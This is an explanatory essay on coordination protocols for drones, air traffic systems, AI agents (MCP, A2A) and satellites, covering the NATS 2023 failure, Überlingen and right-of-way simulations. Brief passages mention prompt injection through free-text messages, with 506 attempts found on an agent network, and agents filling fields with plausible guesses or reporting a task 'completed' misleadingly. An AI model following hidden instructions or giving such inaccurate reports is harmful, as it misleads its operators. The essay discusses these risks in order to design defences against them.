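If a drone leaves its declared volume but should be able to return, its provider changes the flight's status to "nonconforming". The provider can do this without collecting version numbers, because the drone is already off course and a warning should not wait for a conflict check. The provider also declares additional volumes where the drone might go, and other providers can request the drone's position.

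Each position report has fields for horizontal and vertical accuracy, and for whether the position is extrapolated. A provider may enter "unknown" for accuracy, which is better than inventing a figure, but the receiver then needs a rule for how much room to leave around the position. If it treats "unknown" as zero error, it will leave too little room around the least certain positions.

If the drone returns to its plan, the flight becomes active again; otherwise, its status changes to "contingent" and it cannot become normal again. Unmanned Airspace's *OneSky explains strategic deconfliction and monitoring as part of Korea's K-UAM Grand Challenge* describes how one provider handles a contingent flight. The provider predicts the drone's path, shares the volumes with affected users and ends the flight as soon as it safely can. InterUSS's automated tests include attempts to create a new flight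 directly in the nonconforming or contingent state. The discovery service must refuse these attempts, because otherwise an operator could use an emergency status to skip the conflict check.

ASTM estimates that resolving conflicts before take-off makes mid-air collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how often flights go wrong and how many operators participate. If the rules prevented every collision between participants but none involving non-participants, the coverage formula given earlier implies that 90% participation would cut collisions only about fivefold, and that a hundredfold reduction would need about 99.5% participation.

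### Correct messages that mislead

A message can pass every format check and still give the wrong position. Suppose B's provider resolves the earlier conflict by raising B to between 225 and 255 metres, five metres above A's ceiling. F3548 measures altitude in metres from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, but B's software enters metres above sea level. Sea level around Dallas is roughly 25 metres below that model surface, so B will fly between 200 and 230 metres on the standard's scale. It will overlap A by 20 metres, but a comparison of the submitted altitudes will find no conflict.

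An automatic check could catch an altitude below the ground, but it would miss this error because both ranges are plausible. The operators need a test case with a known answer, such as a landmark whose altitude every provider must report identically.

Terms that operators define differently cause similar problems. In F3548, "accepted" means that a flight's plan is registered but not yet in use. The standard does not cover permission to enter airspace, so a drone with an accepted plan can still be forbidden to take off. If an operator's own software uses "accepted" to mean ready to take off, the operator could launch a drone too early.

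### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

On a busy public holiday in August 2023, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The plan complied with international rules. The UK aviation regulator, the CAA, commissioned a review from an outside panel. The panel's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to two places with the same name.

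Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the airline's plan into another format, added extra waypoints (the named points that define a route), and sent the result to NATS, the UK air traffic service. NATS's software had to work out which part of the route crossed UK airspace. It identified the entry point, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them.

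The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, more than 6,000 kilometres away. The software treated them as the same place and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. Because this was impossible, the software shut itself down, as its designers had intended, to keep corrupt data from air traffic controllers.

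The backup system took over and received the same plan. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so it processed the plan the same way and shut down too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

Restarting the processing software did not help. The system that delivered the messages removed a plan from its queue only after the processing software had acknowledged it, which the software could not do once it had shut down. Every time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived first and shut the software down again. According to the panel, both systems were behaving as designed. NATS's engineers knew each system well but knew less about how the two interacted, and they lacked clear documentation of the connections. They contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure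 began. The company estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

Without automatic processing, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it was becoming less accurate, so NATS restricted traffic from 11:00, two and a half hours after the failure. By 13:00 the limit was 30 flights an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

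The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the shutdown protected aircraft despite the extreme disruption. Several smaller airports and airlines first heard about the problem from the media.

The aviation industry already knew that waypoint names were ambiguous, since more than 3,000 waypoints share an abbreviation with another. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicates, but Frequentis Comsoft left out the necessary logic. The panel explained in an addendum that the 2018 version contained a separate check that would have sent the plan to a person and continued processing the others. The manufacturer's 2021 rewrite dropped this check. By the time of the failure, the system had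 processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of circumstances, so its good record was little evidence of how it would handle them.

Attaching a unique code or coordinates to each waypoint would remove the ambiguity, provided every system kept them when converting the plan. F3548 gives every flight a long unique code for the same reason. People can still use the familiar name, but software should not have to match records by name alone.

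### Handling messages that are wrong, late or missing

NATS defended its decision to stop everything, arguing that the software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many, and that discarding a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The CAA's panel accepted the need to protect controllers from bad data but concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan and process the rest.

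The panel has the better argument, because operators can deal with both of NATS's concerns. The receiver can set aside the bad message and all later messages about that flight, alert a person and continue. If several unrelated messages then fail in quick succession, it can assume a wider fault and stop. The sender should likewise move a message out of the main queue after a fixed number of failed deliveries. A backup should also either refuse an input that has just disabled the main system or run different software. Different software is expensive, and NATS reserved it for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar.

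Messages need an expiry time, since an old position report may be worse than none. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the sender cannot tell whether the receiver never got the message or acted on it and then lost its connection. If a purchasing agent sends an order, hears nothing and sends it again, it may buy the goods twice. The usual solution is to give each request a unique number and reuse that number when resending, so that the seller recognises the repeat and returns the original result.

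When a drone traffic provider goes silent, the other providers need to know how to handle its flights. F3548 includes a field for a provider's availability, but after its field test the FAA listed the process for deciding availability as a gap still to be filled. Flights already in the air should keep their reserved space, because the drones are still flying even if the provider's computer has stopped working. The other providers could release the space reserved for flights that have not started, as long as the silent provider knows it must register them again before launch.

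### What MCP and A2A specify

The two main protocols for AI agents cover a much wider range of work than F3548, so they leave more of the meaning for their users to define. In MCP, a tool server gives the agent a list of tools. Each has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields and value types the tool accepts. The language model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and supplies the values. The agent's software sends the request, and the server returns a result or an error.

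MCP therefore specifies how to request an action but not what the action does. A tool named "delete record" might erase a customer's file permanently or move it to an archive. The server can add hints that a tool only reads data, may destroy data or is safe to call twice. Under the specification, an agent's software should not rely on these hints unless they come from a trusted server. A company whose agent uses another company's tool needs some other assurance, such as a contract or a test account where mistakes do no harm.

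In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it text, files or structured data. The receiving agent may open a task, give it an ID and report whether the task is in progress, waiting for more information, completed, failed or rejected. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions, tools or internal reasoning.

This privacy is useful between competitors, but it forces the client to judge the work from the outside. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a courier's agent to deliver a parcel. The courier's agent may report "completed" once it has booked a van, while the retailer's agent takes that to mean the customer has the parcel. Both have used A2A correctly. The protocol can carry a purchase order or a delivery record, but it does not define what those documents contain, so each industry has to add its own definitions.

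### Free text and structured fields

Reid and colleagues describe why agents often fail to settle such differences in conversation. A contractor asks a company's assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the assistant sends a booking agent a short paragraph that omits the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with fields for those details, the blanks would have prompted the agent to ask.

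Reid and colleagues also report research in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding one another, withholding information or drifting from the task. The figure doesn't measure how many of these failures a form would prevent. A form helps only if the sender leaves a field blank when it doesn't know the value, but a language model may fill the field with a plausible guess. The specification should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer and, for important fields, require the sender to say where the value came from.

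Free text also exposes an agent to attack, because a language model may follow instructions hidden in a message it was only supposed to read. Over 72 hours, researchers found 506 such attempts on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A field that accepts only a date or an amount leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

The argument for flexible language is that designers cannot foresee every situation. *Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) gives the example of a storm that closes a port. A conventional routing system returns only that the route is unavailable, and a person has to telephone other carriers. Under the paper's proposal, agents would state their goals, negotiate the meaning of their messages, do the work and then discard the interface. No one would have to maintain a fixed format for every possible request.

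Their paper sets out a concept but does not test it. They accept that fixed protocols suit real-time control better, and their scheme allows agents to act only once they agree sufficiently on meaning. But two agents can believe they agree when they don't, as in the courier example, and operators can't test an interface beforehand if it exists only for a single deal. High-stakes systems can still use part of the idea by letting agents explore options in free text and then requiring them to commit through a fixed form. Nothing in the conversation should bind either side unless it also appears in the form.

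Even a fixed form can fail if firms define its fields differently. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" and "deadline" as examples. At one firm, "authorised" may mean that the price is within the agent's spending limit; at another, that a manager has approved the specific order; and at a payments company, that a bank has reserved the money. A seller that receives "authorised: yes" could ship the goods before the buyer's manager has approved the order.

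Operators can replace the word "authorised" with less ambiguous fields: who approved the order, the maximum price and currency, when the approval expires, and whether the buyer can still cancel. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before committing. That statement should describe consequences, such as "the seller ships today and the buyer cannot cancel". If both agents merely repeat "authorised", they will appear to agree while their operators expect different things.

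### Identity and delegated authority

The receiver also has to know that the sender is who it claims to be and has the right to make the commitment. A digital signature can establish the sender's identity. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key produced the message and that nobody has altered it.

F3548 uses signatures for both purposes. A provider obtains a signed digital pass from an authority that all members trust. The pass names the provider, the service it wants to contact and the kinds of action it may take. Another provider can check the signature without contacting the authority each time, and can reject a pass made out for a different service. Each pass expires within an hour, so if the authority expels a provider and stops issuing it passes, the provider can use any it still holds for no more than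 an hour.

An AI agent's credential has to identify both the agent and the organisation responsible for it, since an operator can create and delete agents in seconds. MCP and A2A support established login methods, which can show that an agent may use a service but not that its owner has agreed to spend $15,000 there. That agreement needs a separate statement of delegated authority covering the permitted actions, the spending limit and the expiry time.

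Reid and colleagues advise that an agent delegating to another agent should generally pass on only a subset of its permissions. The effective spending limit in a chain of delegation is the smallest limit at any step. If a company gives its purchasing agent a $20,000 limit and that agent gives an assistant an $8,000 limit, the assistant can spend no more than $8,000. But three assistants with $8,000 limits could together spend $24,000, which exceeds the purchasing agent's limit, so they also need a shared balance that falls with every purchase.

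Delegation can also let an agent do things through another agent that it isn't permitted to do itself. Suppose an assistant that cannot make payments asks a finance agent to pay an invoice. The finance agent has permission to pay, so it does, without checking whether anyone authorized the assistant to ask. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The finance agent can avoid it by checking the original owner's instructions at every step and ignoring the assistant's assurance that it is authorized.

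### The purchase that used an old limit

The earlier purchasing case shows why an operator also needs a reliable way to withdraw authority. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company's agent is buying server hardware in an online marketplace, and technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Suppose the final price is $15,000.

| Moment | Limit in the company's records | Limit the agent uses |
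|---|---|---|
| Talks begin | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A manager corrects the mistake | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| The agents close at $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Every message is genuine, so nothing looks wrong from the seller's side.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before it commits. This would have caught the change, although the manager could still lower the limit in the moment between the confirmation and the deal. A short expiry time also reduces the exposure. If the agent must renew its authority every hour, it can use an old limit for at most an hour, and for half an hour on average if changes come at random times. With only one check, at the start of a three-day negotiation, it could use an old limit for almost three days.

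Version numbers like those in F3548 could close the remaining gap. The company could give every spending limit a version number and require the agent to include it in the final offer. Before the deal becomes binding, the company's approval service would, in a single step, check that the version is current and the price is within the limit, and reserve the money. The service would refuse the deal if a manager's change to the limit took effect before that step, but the deal would stand if the change came later. The seller would need only a signed "yes" for that price, so the company would not have to reveal how much more it was willing to pay.

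If the approval service is offline, the agent cannot complete any purchase that needs a live check. The company can let the agent use a recent approval for small purchases and hold large ones until the service returns. The marketplace's rules must also make large deals binding only after the live check, because otherwise the seller has no reason to wait for a check that might block the sale.

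## Deciding who must act by fixed rules

Two operators can exchange clear messages about a coming collision and still not know which of them should move. The simplest solution is a rule that all operators accept in advance and build into their machines. The rule makes the two machines behave differently, as the two-machine model requires, without the operators having to discuss it at the time. Airliners have used such a rule since the 1990s, though they have still had a collision in which both computers worked correctly.

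### How TCAS II chooses a direction

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is onboard equipment that warns pilots about a nearby aircraft and, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. In most airliners the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. The system works in five steps, without help from the ground.

1. **Detect other aircraft.** The computer sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. A 2024 presentation by the FAA gives the range as 14 nautical miles (26 kilometres) and the processing cycle as one second.
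2. **Estimate the time left.** The computer divides the distance by the closing speed. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look out, about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is the instruction to climb or descend. It does neither if the aircraft will pass at safely different altitudes.
3. **Choose climb or descend.** The computer calculates the result of each, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds. It prefers the direction that gives more vertical separation. But it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so, which at cruising altitude means 600 feet.
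4. **Reserve the direction.** The computer sends the other aircraft a message that restricts its choice. If the first computer has chosen to climb, the second may only choose to descend. The first repeats the message every second until the danger has passed.
5. **Break a tie.** Usually one computer detects the threat slightly before the other, so its message arrives in time. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The address is a number that identifies the aircraft in its transmissions. Because no two aircraft should share one, the tie-break can't itself end in a tie, as an exchange of random numbers can.

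### One encounter, second by second

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying level towards each other at a combined 720 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by a fifth of a nautical mile every second. B has the higher address. A's altimeter reads 36,010 feet and B's reads 36,005. Each transmits its altitude to the nearest 25 feet, so both transmit 36,000. Each computer compares its own precise altitude with the other's rounded one, calculates that its aircraft is slightly higher, and selects a climb.

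| Time left | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 48 s | 9.6 miles | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 35 s | 7.0 miles | Both computers choose to climb and send their messages |
| 34 s | 6.8 miles | B's computer detects the clash and changes to descend |
| 30 s | 6.0 miles | Both pilots begin to manoeuvre |
| 27 s | 5.4 miles | A is climbing and B descending at 1,500 feet per minute |
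| 0 s | 0 | They pass about 1,400 feet apart |

The last figure comes from the pilot response that TCAS assumes. After five seconds, the pilot accelerates vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity, reaching 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, in about three seconds. The aircraft moves about 39 feet in those three seconds and about 672 feet in the remaining 27, or roughly 710 feet in total. Two aircraft, one climbing and one descending, would end up about 1,420 feet apart.

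If B ignored its advisory and stayed level, A's climb alone would still leave about 700 feet between them. If B also climbed, they would pass within about five feet of each other. A crew that does the opposite of what the system advises is therefore much more dangerous than one that does nothing.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people were both flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. Swiss controllers in Zurich managed that airspace. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

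One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Technical work had removed the visual conflict warning from the working controller's screen and disconnected the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe got a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich by telephone.

The Zurich controller noticed the danger with 43 seconds left and told the Tupolev to descend. Just as he finished speaking, the TCAS computers issued their advisories. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher, so its advisory was to climb and the Boeing's was to descend.

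| Time left | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 s | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 s | | The controller begins his instruction to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies | TCAS advises a climb, just as the crew starts to descend |
| 33 s | | A copilot points out the advisory, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 s | | The controller repeats his instruction |
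| 22 s | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 s | The crew reports its descent to Zurich, but the controller does not hear | |
| 8 s | | TCAS advises a faster climb |
| 0 s | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the descending Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet below it. The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, as he expected. The BFU believes the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

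The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the advisory. It also found organisational causes. Managers at the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights, and the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but it also forbade pilots to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures allowed pilots to use their best judgement. The Boeing's crew had trained under clearer American guidance and had practised their responses in a simulator, while the Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS.

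The BFU's report does not assign liability, so the courts had to decide it. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable for the Swiss controllers' errors in German airspace, and Germany appealed. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Both courts considered the organisations responsible for the controller's work, not only the controller himself.

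### Which instruction prevails

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller told them before, during or after it. ICAO's procedures now require this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, believed advisories should take priority over everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

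There is good reason to rank the computer above the controller in the last half-minute, because the two aircraft's computers have coordinated opposite directions and update their calculations every second, while the Zurich controller had no automatic notice that TCAS had issued an advisory. One objection is that the pilot, who is responsible for the aircraft, should have the final decision. The BFU accepted this in principle but argued that pilots have no better information than TCAS for making that decision. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond effectively takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

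The BFU's final recommendations allow a pilot to decline a dangerous manoeuvre but never to fly the opposite one. This limit on human override is sensible because, in the worked example, declining the manoeuvre halves the separation between the aircraft, while flying the opposite one removes nearly all of it.

The controller needs a rule too. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not change that aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. This rule works only if the controller hears the report. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after it was issued, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report. The BFU therefore recommended developing equipment that sends advisories to controllers automatically.

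Clearer rules have not eliminated the problem. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes an incident in June 2011 in which an Airbus A319 and a small business jet came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had begun following its advisory, then switched to the controller's instruction. This was nine years after Überlingen, in airspace managed from the same country, so operators should expect some people under pressure to obey a familiar voice regardless of the manual.

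Anyone who builds an automatic rule into a machine should therefore list the people who can give the machine or its crew a conflicting instruction. For each of them, the operators need to settle which instruction prevails, from what moment, and how that person will find out that the automatic rule has taken over. They also need to practise these conflicts. If training covers the controller's instructions and the computer's in separate lessons, the crew will have to work out during an emergency which to follow.

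### Making the rule survive disobedience

The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an advisory during an encounter, and a reversal might have saved them. If TCAS had told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev kept descending, the aircraft would have moved apart. But the BFU explains that a reversal required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen they descended almost together, so they never met this condition. The condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

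The same weakness had contributed to a near-collision in Japan the year before. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a change to the reversal logic was formally proposed in 2004, and the laboratory evaluated it with the FAA. Version 7.1, released in 2008, can recognise when two aircraft are climbing or descending together and reverse the advisories. *TCAS II version 7.1* notes that crews do not have to learn anything new, since they still follow the current advisory.

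A reversal can fail if the disobedient crew changes its mind just as the other aircraft reverses, because the two could again move in the same direction. TCAS allows only one such reversal per encounter, so the computers cannot keep swapping directions. Reversals work best when the disobedient crew keeps disobeying, but having them is still better than assuming that everyone will comply.

### Right-of-way rules in orbit

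Satellite operators have no equivalent of TCAS II. They usually learn of a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects, days in advance, and each decides whether to act. Several proposals would give them right-of-way rules like those for ships.

Robin Dickey, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, examined how the international shipping rules of 1972 could apply in orbit. At sea, the vessel that can manoeuvre more easily generally gives way. A powered ship avoids a sailing boat, both avoid a boat that is fishing, and all three avoid a vessel that has lost control. The rule depends on broad categories that other crews can recognise, so nobody has to measure how well each ship can turn.

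In April 2023, the Space Safety Coalition, a group of satellite operators and other space organisations, published a similar scheme, which has five categories. SpaceNews reported that 27 companies and organisations had endorsed it by its release.

- **Non-manoeuvrable** objects include debris and dead satellites. The other craft has to move.
- **Minimally manoeuvrable** satellites can change their orbits only slightly, for instance by altering their drag.
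- **Manoeuvrable** satellites can move when their operators send a command.
- **Satellites with automated collision avoidance** normally move for all three categories above.
- **Crewed spacecraft** usually move whatever the other craft can do, because their operators prefer not to leave the crew's safety to someone else.

Satellites travelling to or from their working orbits also yield to those already in place. If both satellites are in the same category, their operators have to talk to each other.

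This scheme puts the duty to act on those most able to do so, but it also gives operators a reason to understate what their satellites can do. Dickey notes that the Coalition tries to prevent this with a fairly technical definition of "minimally manoeuvrable". The definition helps only if someone can check what operators say about their satellites. A satellite operator may wait some time for tracking data to show that another satellite has moved, whereas ship crews can often see another vessel turn.

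Shipping rules also require a ship with the right of way to act if the other ship fails to. Dickey suggests using a deadline to apply the same principle in orbit. With 72 hours' warning, for example, the first operator might have until 48 hours before the closest approach to begin its manoeuvre. After that, the duty would pass to the second. The rule would also have to stop the first operator from manoeuvring late without agreement, because otherwise both satellites might move into the same space.

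The Coalition's categories are still advisory. Satcat's *Rules of the Road*, the instructions for a commercial coordination service, uses them to suggest who should manoeuvre, but operators can override the suggestion. Satcat also had to add a category for satellites whose abilities are unknown.

### Testing right-of-way rules in simulation

A reasonable-sounding rule can still put most of the work on operators who never agreed to it. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues compared five rules for deciding which satellite must move, using VESTA, a simulator built at Georgia Tech. They modelled 5,824 working satellites in low orbit over one year from January 2023. When the chance of collision exceeded 1 in 100,000, the simulator issued a warning 72 hours before the closest approach. The satellite that had to act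 moved 24 hours before the closest approach, with a target miss distance of 10 kilometres.

They left out debris and encounters within a single large constellation. They also assumed that every satellite could move, every operator complied, and everyone had the correct data. The table shows how many manoeuvres each group made under each rule.

| Who moves | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial | Total |
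|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heavier satellite | 0 | 849 | 306 | 8,592 | 9,747 |
| The lighter satellite | 207 | 1,122 | 364 | 8,023 | 9,716 |
| Military first, then civil government | 17 | 788 | 576 | 8,153 | 9,534 |
| Commercial first, military last | 10 | 144 | 15 | 9,999 | 10,168 |
| The US satellite | 205 | 1,178 | 389 | 8,033 | 9,805 |

The choice of rule changed the total number of manoeuvres by less than 7%, but the 215 military satellites made 15 manoeuvres under one rule and 576 under another. Operators will therefore probably argue more about who has to manoeuvre than about the total.

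Borowitz and colleagues suggest that moving the lighter satellite or the US satellite could be the fairest rule, because each group's share of manoeuvres then roughly matches its share of all satellites. In their figures, however, moving the heavier satellite gives a closer match overall than moving the lighter one, even though university satellites never move under that rule. The differences between each group's share of satellites and its share of manoeuvres add up to 7.6 percentage points when the heavier satellite moves and 9.5 when the lighter one does. A group's share of satellites is also a questionable standard of fairness, since some groups fly in much more crowded orbits than others.

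Fuel gives a stronger reason to move the lighter satellite. For a small manoeuvre, the fuel a satellite needs is approximately

fuel = mΔv / (I × g),

where m is the satellite's mass, Δv is the change in speed, I measures the thruster's efficiency in seconds, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The simulation used 200 seconds for conventional thrusters and 5,000 for the low-thrust engines common in new constellations. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram satellite with conventional thrusters changes its speed by 0.1 metres per second. It uses about 51 grams of fuel. A 260-kilogram satellite with a low-thrust engine uses about 0.6 grams, even allowing for the 20% larger change in speed that such engines typically need.

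Most of that difference comes from the engines, so a rule that considered engine type could save more fuel than one based on mass alone. But it would require another piece of data on every satellite. The researchers found that their sources disagreed about some satellites' mass, ownership or country, and had to combine them into one authoritative list. Real operators would need such a list too, because if two operators' records each show the other's satellite as lighter, each will wait for the other to move.

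### What happens when some operators do not comply

In *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues later used VESTA to simulate one month in a much more crowded future, with 67,626 objects in orbit. They compared the Coalition's rule with two others that require both satellites to move. One splits the manoeuvre equally between the satellites, and the other uses the geometry of the encounter to choose the direction each satellite moves.

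When half of the satellites with a duty to move failed to do so, the two rules that require joint action led to an expected 8 to 11 collisions a year, compared with about 0.55 under the Coalition's rule. When a quarter failed to move, the joint-action rules still led to 4 or 5.

Most of the advantage of the Coalition's rule in this comparison may come from its fallback. The researchers assumed that under this rule the second satellite would move whenever the first did not, provided it could. Under the two joint rules, they assumed that neither would move if either failed to comply. The joint rules might do much better with a fallback. The fallback also depends on the second operator learning in time that the first will not move.

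The researchers also simulated one large constellation, China's planned Guowang network, ignoring the Coalition's rule. Expected collisions stayed low, at 0.018 for the month, because other satellites moved out of the way. Amazon's Kuiper, SpaceX's Starlink and smaller operators did most of the extra manoeuvring. If only US operators complied, expected collisions rose to one or two a year. One country can therefore reduce the risk considerably by acting alone, but its operators will have to do other operators' share of the manoeuvring.

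Even when every operator complied, the Coalition's categories could not distinguish between most of the simulated objects, because about 95% of them had automated collision avoidance. Where the Coalition's rule calls for a discussion, the simulation required the satellite with the higher catalogue number to move. Guowang made more than half of all manoeuvres because it had the highest numbers, which Borowitz and colleagues note they assigned arbitrarily. Still, a tie-break that almost never matters among today's satellites could become the main rule once most operators buy similar equipment.

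### When to rely on a fixed rule

A fixed rule suits TCAS II unusually well. The choice is between climbing and descending, the aircraft carry compatible equipment, and the crews have only about half a minute to act. Discussing who should do what would use up time they need for the manoeuvre. Operators of other machines should check for the same conditions before copying the approach.

Satellite operators often have days to discuss an encounter, but large fleets have too many encounters to discuss each one. At the rate SpaceX reported, Starlink alone makes more than 1,100 avoidance manoeuvres a day. Even if only a small fraction involve another working satellite, a default rule saves operators a lot of effort and lets them concentrate on the cases it handles badly.

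A rule based on mass may need exceptions for a satellite with a crew, a broken thruster or very little fuel. These exceptions are reasonable, but each adds a fact on which the two operators' records can disagree. If exceptions decide a large share of encounters, the operators should either replace the rule or settle those cases individually.

A rule based on machines' abilities causes trouble when a machine's category no longer matches its condition. A satellite may still be listed as "manoeuvrable" after its fuel has run out, so operators need to update its category promptly and the rule needs a fallback. Operators should also look for satellites that are reclassified as less capable soon after a new rule takes effect, since their owners may be avoiding work.

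Operators that haven't adopted the rule are harder to deal with. It is usually safest for a member to assume that an outsider will hold its course, and to move out of the way. But an outsider with its own avoidance software may move too, in which case following the rule could help cause a collision. Members can detect this problem by recording every encounter in which both machines moved or neither did, and noting any outsider involved. If the same outsider keeps appearing in these records, members need a direct agreement with it or more distance from its machines.

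## Deciding who must act case by case

A fixed rule assigns the duty to act before anyone knows which machines will meet. Operators can instead wait until an encounter approaches, then have one of them claim the duty while the other holds its course. This lets them allow for a faulty thruster, low fuel or a private agreement, which a general rule handles badly. But they need early warning of each encounter, somewhere to record claims, and a way to deal with encounters that nobody claims. NASA and SpaceX have built and tested a service that does much of this for satellites that plan their own manoeuvres.

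### How operators learn of a close approach

Conjunction screening compares a satellite's predicted path with the paths of other objects in orbit. US operators rely on the 19th Space Defense Squadron, a military unit, for this. Newman and Hejduk (2024) explain in *Automating Maneuvers* that an operator first submits the satellite's predicted trajectory. This lists its future positions and velocities, accounts for any planned manoeuvres, and estimates the possible error in each position. The squadron surrounds the satellite with an imaginary volume, moves it along the trajectory, typically for a week ahead, and looks for objects whose volumes overlap it. For each one, it sends the operator both objects' expected positions when they pass, along with the uncertainty in those positions. The operator then calculates the chance of a collision and decides whether to move the satellite.

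That chance depends on how accurately the operators know the satellites' positions, as well as on how closely they expect them to pass. In a simplified version of the calculation, errors follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. Let d be the predicted miss distance, R the combined radius of the two satellites, and σ the standard deviation of the error in their relative position. When R is much smaller than σ,

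P(collision) ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

For a combined radius of 10 metres, this gives:

| Predicted miss | σ = 100 m | σ = 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1 in 240 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 m | Practically zero | 1 in 37,000 |

An operator that understates its errors can therefore make the risk look higher or lower than it is. If the true σ is 500 metres but the operator reports 100, a predicted miss of 60 metres looks about twenty times as dangerous as it is, while a predicted miss of 1,000 metres looks safe.

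Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX have all signed *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), a guide from AIAA, an American engineering society. It recommends manoeuvring if the chance of collision still exceeds 1 in 10,000 when the operator has to commit, and reducing that chance to about 3 in a million. Operators should consider a stricter threshold, such as 1 in 100,000, if a collision would probably create more than 50 fragments. They should also check that the new path creates no other serious close approach, usually for the 48 hours after the original one.

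### Why screening every eight hours is too slow

The squadron screens trajectories every eight hours. A new plan can miss one screening and have to wait for the next, so Newman and Hejduk say satellites with automated manoeuvring need to share a plan 16 hours before carrying it out.

According to Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, each Starlink satellite recalculates its path about every ten minutes. It typically carries out a manoeuvre within about five hours of settling the plan when in its working orbit, and within about an hour when climbing or descending. It can therefore finish moving before the squadron has screened the plan.

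SpaceX found a partial way round the delay. The squadron screens a large volume of space around each Starlink satellite, so its messages cover many nearby objects, and the satellite's software checks possible manoeuvres against those objects. This works for debris, whose path is fairly predictable. It also works for a conventional satellite if the operator promises to keep it on its published path. NASA made that promise in its agreement with SpaceX, and announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead.

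The method fails when both satellites plan their moves at short notice. Even if one is told to give way, the other may be about to make a routine orbit correction, as Starlink satellites often do every day. The satellite giving way could choose a safe path, only for the other to move into it an hour later. Right-of-way rules for such satellites therefore work only if plans are shared quickly.

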